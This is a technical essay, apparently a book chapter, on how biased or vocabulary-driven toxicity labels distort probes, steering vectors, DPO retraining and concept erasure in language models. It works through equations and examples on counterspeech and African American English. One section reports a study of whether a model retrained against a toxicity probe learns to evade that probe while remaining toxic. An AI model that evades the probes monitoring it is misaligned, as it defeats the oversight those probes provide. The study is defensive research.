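Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who calls Henri an idiot uses the insult, while someone who complains that Bob called Henri an idiot only mentions it. Counterspeech challenges hateful claims, so it often has to mention them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) found that language models at the time often missed the difference and flagged counterspeech. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors.

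HateCheck has 173 cases that quote hate speech to challenge it. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Llama-3 got 94% of these wrong on average, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. In Wang and Song's tests, the newer MiniMax M3.1 Flash got 27 of them (16%) wrong. Small guard models can still do much worse. Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, from 2025, flagged about 65% of the counterspeech they tested.

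These mistakes should be fixable because the clue is usually in the text. MiniMax's explanations even described the text as a quotation, but still treated repeating a derogatory phrase as objectionable. That rule might suit a moderator who wants to keep certain words off a site, but it would be wrong for a direction meant to capture language that harms people. The labels on Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments have the same problem, because they don't use the annotators' answers about whether an attack was only quoted.

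### Harm without harmful words

A labeler who relies on vocabulary will also miss harm expressed in ordinary words. Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages to test whether systems rank implicit hate above harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as counterspeech. Implicit hate contains no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. They compared a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models with individual native speakers who had labeled the same sentences.

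The systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The table gives results for the two strongest systems in five of the languages. Each system's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The native speakers' score is their balanced accuracy.

| Language | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
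|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

French accounts for three of the four exceptions, probably because native speakers judged 55% of the French sentences labeled harmless to be hateful. The English labels meet an unusually high standard because HateCheck's developers kept only cases where most annotators agreed with the intended label. The guard models are also designed to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech.

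The native speakers saw only the text, so their results show that the text contained the clue. These 55 comparisons are therefore evidence about labelers who overlook clues in the text, not about cases like the secrecy message, where the clue is missing. Sabadin and colleagues say they know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams. They also argue that systems which look for harmful behavior, such as asking a child to keep a secret, would work better across languages, but they haven't tested this. All three have ties to Tuteliq, which develops such systems, and they disclose their interest in the argument. They didn't test any Tuteliq product.

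Labelers can also miss explicit hostility because of whom it targets. Wang and Song changed only the group named in HateCheck's sentences. Hy4 Preview, one of the four models they tested, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It labeled "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, and that reduction could be due to chance.

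If the target concept is harmful language in general, some of the models' answers are better labels than HateCheck's. All four models got the same 26 cases wrong by HateCheck's labels, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups without special protection, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group.

Missed harm distorts a direction in much the same way as false alarms do. Take 1,000 invented texts, of which 100 are explicit attacks, 100 are implicit ones and 800 are harmless. A labeler catches 90 of the explicit attacks and 20 of the implicit ones and makes no other mistakes. Of the 110 texts labeled toxic, 82% are explicit attacks and 18% are implicit. Of the 890 labeled non-toxic, 1% are explicit and 9% are implicit. If each kind of attack adds its own vector to the activations, the difference in means is

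v ≈ 0.81 m_explicit + 0.09 m_implicit

With correct labels, both weights would be 0.5. This labeler has no false alarms and labels 91% of the texts correctly, but the direction weights implicit attacks only about a ninth as much as explicit ones.

With suitable labels, a linear method can detect a good deal of implicit hate. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) trained linear probes on text representations from the model NV-Embed. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit statements about minority groups, the probe came within two points of the F1 score of a fully retrained NV-Embed. On two other datasets, a different retrained model beat the probe. Probes have also missed indirect language about self-harm. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), the posts they missed mostly used figurative language,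 referred to pop culture, or discussed legal matters or news.

### Probes on matched pairs

No one seems to have published a test of whether a concept direction can separate reclaimed slurs from hostile ones, or quotations from attacks. The closest is Schwarz's study of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. For example, a request to analyze a malicious program during an authorized investigation shares much of its vocabulary with a request to prepare that program for an attack.

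Schwarz computed difference-in-means directions in five models from 100 clearly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. On new requests of the same two kinds, the directions had an AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999. On 70 matched pairs of one harmful and one legitimate request, the AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. The harmful request still scored higher than the legitimate one in at least 83% of the pairs, but no single threshold worked well across them. The thresholds chosen on the original data caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Other probes trained on the original data blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

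The problem here was the original examples rather than their labels, because the examples had never required a direction to distinguish between two requests on the same topic. When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs in three of the models, their AUROC on held-out pairs was at least 0.98. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.955 after the same kind of training, so wording accounted for much of the difference between the paired requests. Language models had written the pairs, which may have made the wording more regular than in real requests.

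A toxicity direction may have a similar weakness if most of its toxic examples contain slurs and few of its harmless ones do. Matched examples would probably help with HateCheck's sentences about queer people, but they wouldn't help with the secrecy message. Schwarz notes that a probe still can't detect whether someone really has authorization.

Some work suggests that directions react to single words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that classified talk about game strategy as harmful intent because of a few keywords. A probe that required evidence across more of the text avoided some of these mistakes. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) listed the 50 tokens closest to a toxicity direction in each of two small models. The lists include "Gay" and "Jews", but also "WorldCat" and "politico", so they are weak evidence of what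 the directions represent.

### One sentence or a whole conversation

How researchers combine tokens strongly affects the scores of quoted insults. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for instance, averages the activations of up to 64 tokens of a model's reply. Suppose a ten-token insult has four tokens that each score 1 and six that score 0, for an average of 0.4. If someone quotes it and adds thirty tokens of objection that score 0, the average falls to 0.1. Thirty tokens about the weather would have the same effect. Unless the objection lowers the score more than unrelated text would, the drop reflects only the added length.

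In most language models, each token's activations also depend only on the text up to that point. If a post quotes an insult and then condemns it, the activations for the insult can't reflect the condemnation, but they are still included in the average. Using only the last token avoids this problem because its activations can draw on the whole post. Taking the largest value over all tokens, as Schwarz's main method did for each number in the activations, makes the problem worse because a later objection can't reduce a high value from the quotation.

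The last token of a whole conversation could in principle carry the missing facts about who is speaking to whom. But a direction computed from isolated sentences has had no examples from which to learn how those facts matter. Even one computed from conversations could run into a problem if it has to treat the speaker's identity as a separate property. Consider a score of this form, where each term is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't:

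score = slur + threat − author in the community

An outsider's slur scores 1 and a community member's friendly slur scores 0, as they should. But a community member's threat also scores 0, so the monitor misses it. The direction can't lower the score of the friendly slur without lowering the score of everything community members write, unless the model has a separate signal for the friendly use of a slur. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

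Early results suggest that harmful replies are harder to predict when the harm depends on context. *AERIC* (2026) used small linear probes on a model's activations, and found a set of context-dependent dialogues more difficult than a set of harmful advice. Better data is becoming available. For *ToxiREX* (2026), Schouten, Markov and Vossen had native speakers of six languages label almost 3,000 Reddit comments, each shown within its thread. The annotators often disagreed because a comment had more than one defensible reading.

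GPT-4o labeled the larger part of that dataset, which has about 125,000 comments for training. It had also chosen which threads to include, keeping the roughly 10% it judged toxic. Schouten and colleagues expected this to preserve most of the toxicity, since language models tend to overflag. But if GPT-4o missed the harm in a thread entirely, the native speakers never saw that thread, so the test can't count the miss.

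A conversation also contains only what people choose to write. An adult can claim to be 14, and a direction applied to the whole exchange is applied to the lie too. Collecting more context also exposes more private conversation to analysis, as Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge. Chance and Chang suggest leaving cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers. That could work if the reviewers can look at the account or ask the people involved, but a reviewer who sees only the post lacks the same facts as the model.

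## Steering and retraining a model with a flawed direction

Steering and retraining change what the model writes, so a labeling error can affect text that no labeler has ever seen.

### Subtracting the direction

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used toxicity labels to change a model. They ran 561,808 comments from Jigsaw's toxic comment collection through GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, and averaged the last layer's activations over each comment's tokens. A linear probe trained on these averages correctly predicted 94% of the held-out labels.

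That accuracy is less impressive if most of the comments are non-toxic. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) used 159,571 comments from the same Jigsaw competition, 90% of which were labeled non-toxic. Its toxicity probe reached 91% accuracy, but a probe that called every comment non-toxic would have reached 90%.

To steer GPT-2, Lee and colleagues subtracted α times the probe's weight vector W from the last layer's activation x at every step of writing. They gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. Perspective's average score for the continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.245. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.6. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.)

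Subtracting a vector this late works much like a penalty on particular words. To choose the next token, the model gives each candidate w a score, which is roughly the dot product of x with the token's own vector e_w. After the subtraction the score is

e_w · x − α(e_w · W)

Apart from a rescaling step before the output, the second term depends on the word and not on the context. Suppose the term is 2 for "ass" and 0 for "car", and the model considers the two words equally likely after "I saw his". Steering then makes "car" about 7.4 times as likely as "ass" (e² ≈ 7.4). Steering changes the odds by the same factor after "I'm going to kick his". If the labeler marked a friendly use of a word as toxic, steering makes the model less likely to write that word in both friendly and hostile sentences. The effects of steering at an earlier layer can vary more with context, because later layers still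 process the changed activations.

In the two-property model from earlier, the biased labeler produced v ≈ 0.69 m_H + 0.14 m_D. Cancelling the harm in a harmful text requires subtracting about 1.45v, which also removes about a fifth of the dialect vector from any text in African American English (AAE). Plain steering subtracts the same amount from every text, including harmless ones.

### Suppressing the neurons that align with it

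Researchers can also look for the parts of the model that write toxic text. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has a block of 4,096 units, called neurons. Neuron i has a key vector k_i, which determines how strongly it responds to the current activation, and a value vector v_i, which it adds to the activation in proportion to that response:

output = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = σ(x · k_i)

The function σ is close to zero for most negative inputs and grows with positive ones. Lee and colleagues compared the value vectors with their probe and kept the 128 most similar vectors. Many of these make swear words more likely. One promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes sexual terms. Neurons count as toxic if their value vectors are similar enough to the probe, so if the probe had learned to react to AAE, neurons that promote ordinary AAE words could count as toxic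 too.

They then retrained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, relative to the original model. The preferred continuations were GPT-2's ordinary ones. To get the dispreferred ones, they used the probe to push GPT-2 toward toxicity while it wrote. If the Jigsaw labels led the probe to wrongly associate something with toxicity, it could appear in the dispreferred continuations, and DPO would then teach the model to avoid it.

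DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. The toxic value vectors remained, but the neurons activated less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the key vectors by ten, the score went back up to 0.458.

Later work found that these neurons explain only part of the effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models before DPO and set the 256 neurons most similar to a toxicity probe to their post-DPO values. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from tiny changes across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these changes moved the activation away from the probe's direction, and the others moved it closer.

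Yang and colleagues could match or beat DPO without retraining by changing the responses of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. They raised or lowered each of these responses depending on whether the neuron's value vector pointed along the probe or against it. An error in the probe would therefore affect a very large number of small edits, and inspecting a few suspicious neurons would not reveal it.

They also replaced the probe with a direction that needed no labeled comments. It was the average vector of five swear words minus the average vector of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". When they edited 60% of the neurons, this direction cut toxicity scores by 48% to 68%, compared with 59% to 81% for the probe. So a direction for swearing achieved most of the probe's measured reduction in toxicity. This may be partly because the grader, Detoxify, scores profanity as toxic whatever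 its intent.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) also found in *GloSS over Toxicity* that suppressing toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium lowered its toxicity score by less than 0.08. They argue that toxicity occupies a "global toxic subspace", a small set of directions that many layers share. To find it, they compared each layer's outputs for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and extracted the directions along which the outputs differed most. They kept the directions whose closest vocabulary words included the most entries from a list of bad words. They then changed the weights so that the neurons could no longer produce output along those directions.

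Removing 4 of 1,024 directions from GPT-2 medium lowered the toxicity score from 0.480 to 0.208, and removing 45 of 4,096 from Mistral-7B lowered it from 0.425 to 0.271. Removing random directions had little effect, so the method finds something related to toxicity. But the word list acts as a second labeler. It favors directions near swear words and sexual terms, and some of the directions it selects for removal look innocent. The words closest to one direction removed from GPT-J include "males" and "Females", and those closest to one removed from OPT include "male" and "female". Duan and colleagues tested the models' general ability on Wikipedia text and found that perplexity changed little, but an average over Wikipedia could easily hide worse writing about men and women.

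### Letting a probe choose the training examples

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz trained probes on Detoxify's labels, then used the probes to retrain a language model. They gave Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, toxic comments from Civil Comments and asked it to respond. They labeled a response toxic if Detoxify scored it 0.5 or higher. They then trained each probe to predict these labels from the model's activations on 500 responses.

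For retraining, the model generated five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The probe scored the replies, and each DPO pair used the lowest-scoring reply as the preferred response and the highest-scoring reply as the rejected one. A comparison run used Detoxify directly to choose the pairs.

Before training, Detoxify classified 23 of the model's replies to 100 new comments as toxic. After training, it classified 14 as toxic with one probe, 15 with an average of ten probes and 11 with Detoxify in place of a probe. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and tested it on only 100 comments, so these differences are weak evidence that any of the three methods works better than the others.

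Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of five replies can magnify a small bias. If each reply independently had a 23% chance of being toxic, all five would be non-toxic for 27% of the comments. The real share is probably higher, because some comments provoke more toxic replies than others. Even when all five are non-toxic, the procedure rejects one. The probe from the worked example gives a harmless AAE reply a score of 0.22 and a harmless standard English reply 0.06, so the procedure would reject the AAE reply. DPO ignores the size of the gap, so this pair counts as much as one between an insult and a polite answer. If all five replies are in AAE, dialect adds the same amount to each score and doesn't affect which one is rejected. The training would therefore mainly discourage the model from using AAE where it might also have used standard English.

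Wehner and Fritz also tried putting the probe into the training target. They trained the model to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty for activations that the probe considered toxic:

loss = prediction error + λ × (probe's probability of "toxic")

The penalty pushes activations back along the probe's weight vector, including any part of it that represents dialect. The penalty had little effect on toxicity. Imitating the comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. In a separate test with ten probes, the share of toxic replies ranged from 32% to 42% for penalties from λ = 1 to λ = 1,000, with no clear trend.

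The study mainly tested whether a model would learn to evade the probe while remaining toxic. After DPO with one probe, that probe still ranked a toxic reply above a non-toxic one 97.7% of the time, and probes not used in training did so 93.8% of the time. When Detoxify was used to choose the pairs, the figure for probes not used in training was only 86.6%. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs with a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects. However, these figures measure agreement with Detoxify, so a model that had learned to avoid everything Detoxify rates as toxic, including friendly slang, would score just as well.

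### Ten probes with little in common

Wehner and Fritz compared the weight vectors of ten probes, each trained on a different set of 500 responses. The average cosine similarity was 0.25, ranging from about 0.17 to 0.33. This looks low for probes of the same concept, trained in the same way on labels from the same classifier.

It is still far above chance. Two random directions in a space of about a thousand dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Suppose that each probe consists of a shared direction u plus an independent part e_i that depends on its sample, all of length 1:

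w_i = √ρ u + √(1 − ρ) e_i

The similarity between two such probes is about ρ, so here ρ = 0.25. Each probe then has a similarity of √0.25 = 0.5 with the shared direction u, and three quarters of its squared length comes from its particular 500 examples. Steering with one such probe therefore pushes the model mostly in directions that another sample would not have produced. Averaging ten probes raises the similarity with u to about 0.88.

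Wehner and Fritz give three explanations for the differences: the samples vary, many directions in a large space classify about equally well, and training settles in different local minima. The first two are plausible because the 500 examples are fewer than the dimensions, so they leave the direction poorly determined. Local minima can't explain the differences, because logistic regression with their kind of regularization has only one minimum for a given dataset.

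Probes with quite different weights can rank texts in nearly the same order if the activations vary little along the directions where the weights differ, so the low similarity does not show that the probes measure different concepts. The high scores of the probes not used in training suggest that something like this happened.

It also doesn't show that the probes make different mistakes. Wehner and Fritz expect probes with dissimilar weights to share fewer failures, which is reasonable for failures caused by an odd sample. But all ten probes learned from Detoxify's scores. If Detoxify scores AAE too high, every sample contains that error, and it becomes part of u. Averaging the probes reduces the noise from individual samples but leaves Detoxify's bias in place.

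### One direction or several

Cho and colleagues suspected that a single toxicity direction mostly represents the kinds of toxicity that are common in the labels. Their Jigsaw comments included 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults, but only 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats. They trained a separate vector for each category and one for toxic comments that fit none of them. As GPT-2 Large generated text, they subtracted the vector most similar to its current activations, or none if all similarities were negative.

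The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores for the continuations, grouped by the kind of toxicity that was strongest in the prompt.

| Kind of prompt | No steering | One vector | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |

The single vector cut scores by 48% for obscene prompts and 47% for insults, but by 41% for threats and 32% for identity attacks. It helped less with threats and identity attacks, the two rarer categories, but Cho and colleagues overstate this when they say it failed on them. Rarity also doesn't fully explain the single vector's limits, because insults were common in the labels and the separate vectors still left insult scores almost 50% lower than the single vector did.

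The similarities between the vectors also suggest that the label "toxic" covers several things. The insult and obscene vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the obscene and threat vectors had a similarity of only 0.18. Without the vector for uncategorized toxicity, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.27, so Jigsaw's named categories evidently leave out much of what Perspective scores as toxic.

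However, separate vectors can make the sampling correlation worse. The words closest to the vector for identity attacks were "gays", "homosexuals", "homophobia" and "Jews". Adding a training term that made the vectors less alike changed the list to "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT". Subtracting such a vector makes the model less likely to name these groups. This would reduce both attacks on them and harmless sentences about them, and the toxicity score doesn't measure the two effects separately.

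*CausalDetox* (2026) builds a new vector for each input from the most similar labeled examples. In the two-property model, this would help with dialect in the same way as balancing the examples. If an AAE input's neighbors are all in AAE, the difference in means is 0.44 m_H with the worked example's numbers, and there is no dialect term. Neither method would help if the labeler reacted to particular AAE words.

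The failed attempt in *From Directions to Cones* is weaker evidence against a single toxicity direction. The researchers removed the difference in means computed from ToxiGen, but the models did not write toxic text. When they instead removed the difference between the activations of a model that writes toxic text and one that doesn't, the output was gibberish. Toxicity may well have no single direction in these models, but a direction could track toxic statements accurately and still fail this test, because whether safety-trained models start writing toxic text depends on what makes them refuse as well as on how they represent toxicity.

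### What detoxification did to AAE in 2021

The best evidence of side effects comes from older methods. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four of them to GPT-2 medium, using labels from Civil Comments:

- DAPT continues the model's training on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's activations and edits the activations to lower the classifier's score as the model writes.
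- GeDi adjusts the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the labeled comments.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one a classifier considers least toxic.

They measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English, on AAE versions of the same tweets, and on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They left filtering out of this test because it doesn't change the model's predictions. The other three methods all made the model worse at predicting harmless text, especially AAE and text with identity mentions. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those with identity mentions. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English, and with GeDi at its strongest setting that ratio rose to almost 400.

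Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 AAE prompts and 50 white-aligned prompts with the original model's. The detoxified models lost more quality on the AAE prompts, especially by changing the subject. These ratings deserve some caution because, as Xu and colleagues point out, crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with AAE.

The researchers attribute the loss to the labels. They argue that annotators mistake African American English (AAE) for toxicity, that many toxic comments target minorities, and that each method learns to avoid whatever correlates with the toxic label. Similar results across several methods support this explanation, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Part of the loss may come from the shift from news comments to tweets, and AAE tweets may differ more from the comments than white-aligned tweets do.

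PPLM is the closest of the four to activation steering. If a linear classifier with weights w reads an activation h directly and gives it a probability p of being toxic, the change in h that most quickly makes "non-toxic" more likely is

−p w

This is a step backward along the probe's direction, and the step is longer when the text looks more toxic. The match with PPLM is only approximate because PPLM's edits pass through more of the network.

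### The missing measurement for steering

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for steering with a toxicity direction. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) warns that detoxification can harm a model's handling of harmless text by and about marginalized groups, but does not measure this for its own steering method. The claim that steering away from toxicity harms a model's handling of AAE is therefore an inference from biased labels, the way directions are computed, and the results for PPLM. It may not hold in every case, since Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers image generators, hardly penalized AAE prompts.

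*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that adding a dialect direction makes models continue AAE in AAE more often, which gives some reason to expect that subtracting a vector containing some of that direction would make them do so less often. Even without steering, five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room" after "But I ain't doing no dishes". The same team has released 17,479 AAE tweets with standard versions. One could run a model on the harmless ones with and without steering, and compare how much its perplexity rises in each dialect.

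The usual checks would miss the problem. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, measured side effects by perplexity on Wikipedia and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, neither of which is a test of AAE. To limit side effects, they add a gate g(h) between 0 and 1 that decides how much steering each token receives:

h ← (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) × (steered h)

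The gate is a logistic regression trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary steering with a difference in means lowered the share of toxic output from 25.5% to 13.7%. Adding the gate lowered it to 8.6% and slightly improved perplexity.

A gate like this leaves text unsteered when it looks harmless to the labeler, so if the labels are biased against AAE, the gate will tend to open for it. With the worked example's scores of 0.22 for harmless AAE and 0.06 for harmless standard English, AAE would receive nearly four times as much steering. Results on Wikipedia would improve because the gate stays closed there, but AAE speakers would still get most of the unnecessary steering.

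### Harm that the labels missed

Steering with a flawed direction can also leave harm in place. In the earlier example of a labeler who catches most explicit attacks but few implicit ones, the difference in means was about 0.81 m_explicit + 0.09 m_implicit. Subtracting enough of it to cancel an explicit attack removes only 11% of an implicit one. Cancelling the implicit attack would take nine times the strength, and the steering would probably ruin the text before reaching that point.

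Retraining can make the harm that a probe misses more common. Suppose a model writes five replies to a comment about immigrants. One swears at the commenter, and another says politely that immigrants are less intelligent. If the probe learned from labels that track vocabulary, the polite reply may get the lowest harm score of the five. It then becomes the preferred example, and DPO makes the model more likely to write such replies.

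Lee and colleagues report a small example of the same kind. GPT-2 originally completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word. After they subtracted one of the toxic value vectors, its most likely next word was "work", as it was after DPO. The new sentence contains no swear word, but it is still an insult.

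## Erasing a concept that the labels define

Erasure changes activations so that nobody can predict a concept from them. Researchers mostly use it on attributes such as gender, either to stop a classifier from relying on them or to see what a model does without the information. They rarely want to erase toxicity from a model that writes text. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model that can't recognize toxic text might write more of it. Any erasure method learns the concept from labels, so it can remove everything that predicts the labels and still leave part of the target concept behind.

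### From one gender direction to iterative projection

Early work was on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. A typical method took a direction such as "he" minus "she" and removed the part of each neutral word's embedding that lay along it. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two debiasing methods and found that they greatly reduced bias as the methods defined it. But the distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and one could use those distances to recover it.

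Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used classifiers to find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe with weights w to predict the label and then subtracts the part of each activation that lies along w:

h ← h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

The probe now gives every text the same score. A new probe may still predict the labels from other directions, so the method trains one on the changed activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

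Ravfogel and colleagues labeled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the he-minus-she direction. After 35 rounds of erasure on the word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0%. Because the labels came from a concept direction, the experiment could only test the removal of gender bias as that direction measures it.

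Thirty-five rounds also remove a lot besides the concept, since Kumar and colleagues showed that each probe can pick up correlated features. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on the two groups' means worked about as well against linear classifiers and disturbed the other words less.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one projection can be enough. A linear predictor's average output over a group of texts equals its output for the group's mean activation. If the texts labeled toxic and non-toxic have the same mean activation, the predictor's average output is the same for both. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing the outputs for each group with their average never increases the expected loss. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as any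 linear predictor.

The converse also holds: if the means differ, some linear predictor beats the constant guess. For a yes-or-no label L, the covariance between the activation and the label is

Cov(h, L) = P(L=1) P(L=0) v

where v is the difference in means. So the condition for successful linear erasure is that every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label.

Setting all activations to zero would satisfy this, but it would also destroy everything else. LEACE finds the map that satisfies the condition with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a yes-or-no label it comes to

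h ← h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · v)] v, with w = Σ⁻¹v

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, so w is the direction of the least-squares probe. LEACE measures each text's activation along the probe's direction and subtracts a proportional amount of the difference in means. The term in square brackets is on average exactly 1 larger for texts labeled toxic than for the others, so the subtraction makes the two means equal.

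The edit can be very small. To erase 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT, a language model from 2018, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the labels better than chance. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

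The guarantee is exact for linear predictors with convex losses, on the data used to compute the map. It applies to L, and the target concept doesn't appear in the derivation. Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech from every layer of several language models, using tags from the automatic tagger SpaCy. LLaMA-7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. Strictly, this shows how much the model relies on whatever predicts SpaCy's tags. The difference between the labels and the concept itself probably matters little for nouns and verbs, but it can matter a good deal for toxicity.

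### The worked example after erasure

In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, the labeler wrongly flags 25% of the harmless texts in African American English (AAE) and 5% of the harmless texts in standard English. The least-squares probe's output is 0.06 + 0.81 H + 0.16 D.

Suppose there is no noise, so that the activations vary only with harm and dialect. Erasure then removes one of two dimensions. Harm and dialect are uncorrelated and equally common, so what remains is a single number that is uncorrelated with the labels:

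r = 0.98 D − 0.19 H

The share of the variance in real harm that a linear predictor can still recover from r is

0.16² / (0.81² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.04

Erasure also removes the same share of the variance in dialect. With correct labels, r would equal D, so erasure would remove all of the harm and none of the dialect.

Both shares grow as the labeler gets worse. The table varies only the share of harmless AAE texts that the labeler flags.

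| Harmless AAE texts flagged | Labels that are correct | Harm variance left, and dialect variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.0% | 0% |
| 25% | 90.8% | 4% |
| 50% | 86.8% | 18% |
| 75% | 82.8% | 38% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 50% |

In the last row, the labeler flags 90% of AAE texts whether or not they are harmful. Sap and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 46% for AAE and 9% for white-aligned English for their 2019 classifier. If we use those rates instead, the share is 14%.

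A modest bias does little damage here because the shares depend on the square of the tilt. Dialect has about a fifth of harm's weight in the probe, and a fifth squared is 4%. The lengths of the harm and dialect vectors strongly affected scores from the difference in means, but they don't matter here because a linear predictor can rescale whatever remains.

The 4% is a bit too reassuring, though. The four kinds of text still have different values of r:

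| Text | r |
|---|---|
| Harmful, standard | −0.19 |
| Harmless, standard | 0 |
| Harmful, AAE | 0.79 |
| Harmless, AAE | 0.98 |

Together, r and a text's dialect show exactly whether the text is harmful. Even without the dialect, flagging every text with r below −0.1 catches 160 of the 200 harmful texts with no false alarms. This does not violate the guarantee, which limits the average loss, not the accuracy of every cutoff. A probe trained on the labels in the usual way would give r a weight of zero, so it would not find that cutoff. Harmful and harmless texts in the same dialect now differ by only 0.19 in r, so noise in real activations would blur the difference.

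Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender could be unpredictable across a whole set of biographies but predictable within those of nurses. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that some such leakage is unavoidable if the label is more common in one group than another and the erased activations still have different means in the two groups. The label then remains linearly predictable within at least one group. Both conditions hold here, because the labeler calls AAE texts toxic more often than standard ones and r still separates the dialects.

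To fix this, He and colleagues compute the erasure from differences within each group. In the example, this would remove harm completely and leave dialect alone, despite the biased labels, because dialect is constant within each group. The method requires a dialect label for every text used to compute the map. Like balancing the examples, it wouldn't help if the labeler reacted to particular AAE words.

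### When the sample is skewed

Correct labels don't guarantee clean erasure either. In the earlier skewed collection, where harm was more common in AAE, erasing harm with correct labels removes all of the harm and about 6% of the variance in dialect. But applying the same map to texts in which harm is equally common in both dialects leaves about 6% of the variance in harm linearly predictable.

Singh and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on skew, using sentiment in place of harm. They took tweets labeled by dialect (AAE or standard English) and by sentiment (positive or negative, based on emojis). From these they made subsets with equal numbers of each dialect and each sentiment, but varied the share of positive tweets that were in AAE. For each subset they trained a linear classifier to predict sentiment from Llama-2-7B's activations.

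They then shifted the standard English activations so that their mean matched that of the AAE activations. Like LEACE, this makes dialect linearly unpredictable, but it moves only one group's activations. The error gap in the table is how much the classifier's accuracy on tweets of the same sentiment typically differs between the dialects.

| AAE share of positive tweets | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
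|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 75% | 0.108 | 0.031 | 87.8% | 75.6% |
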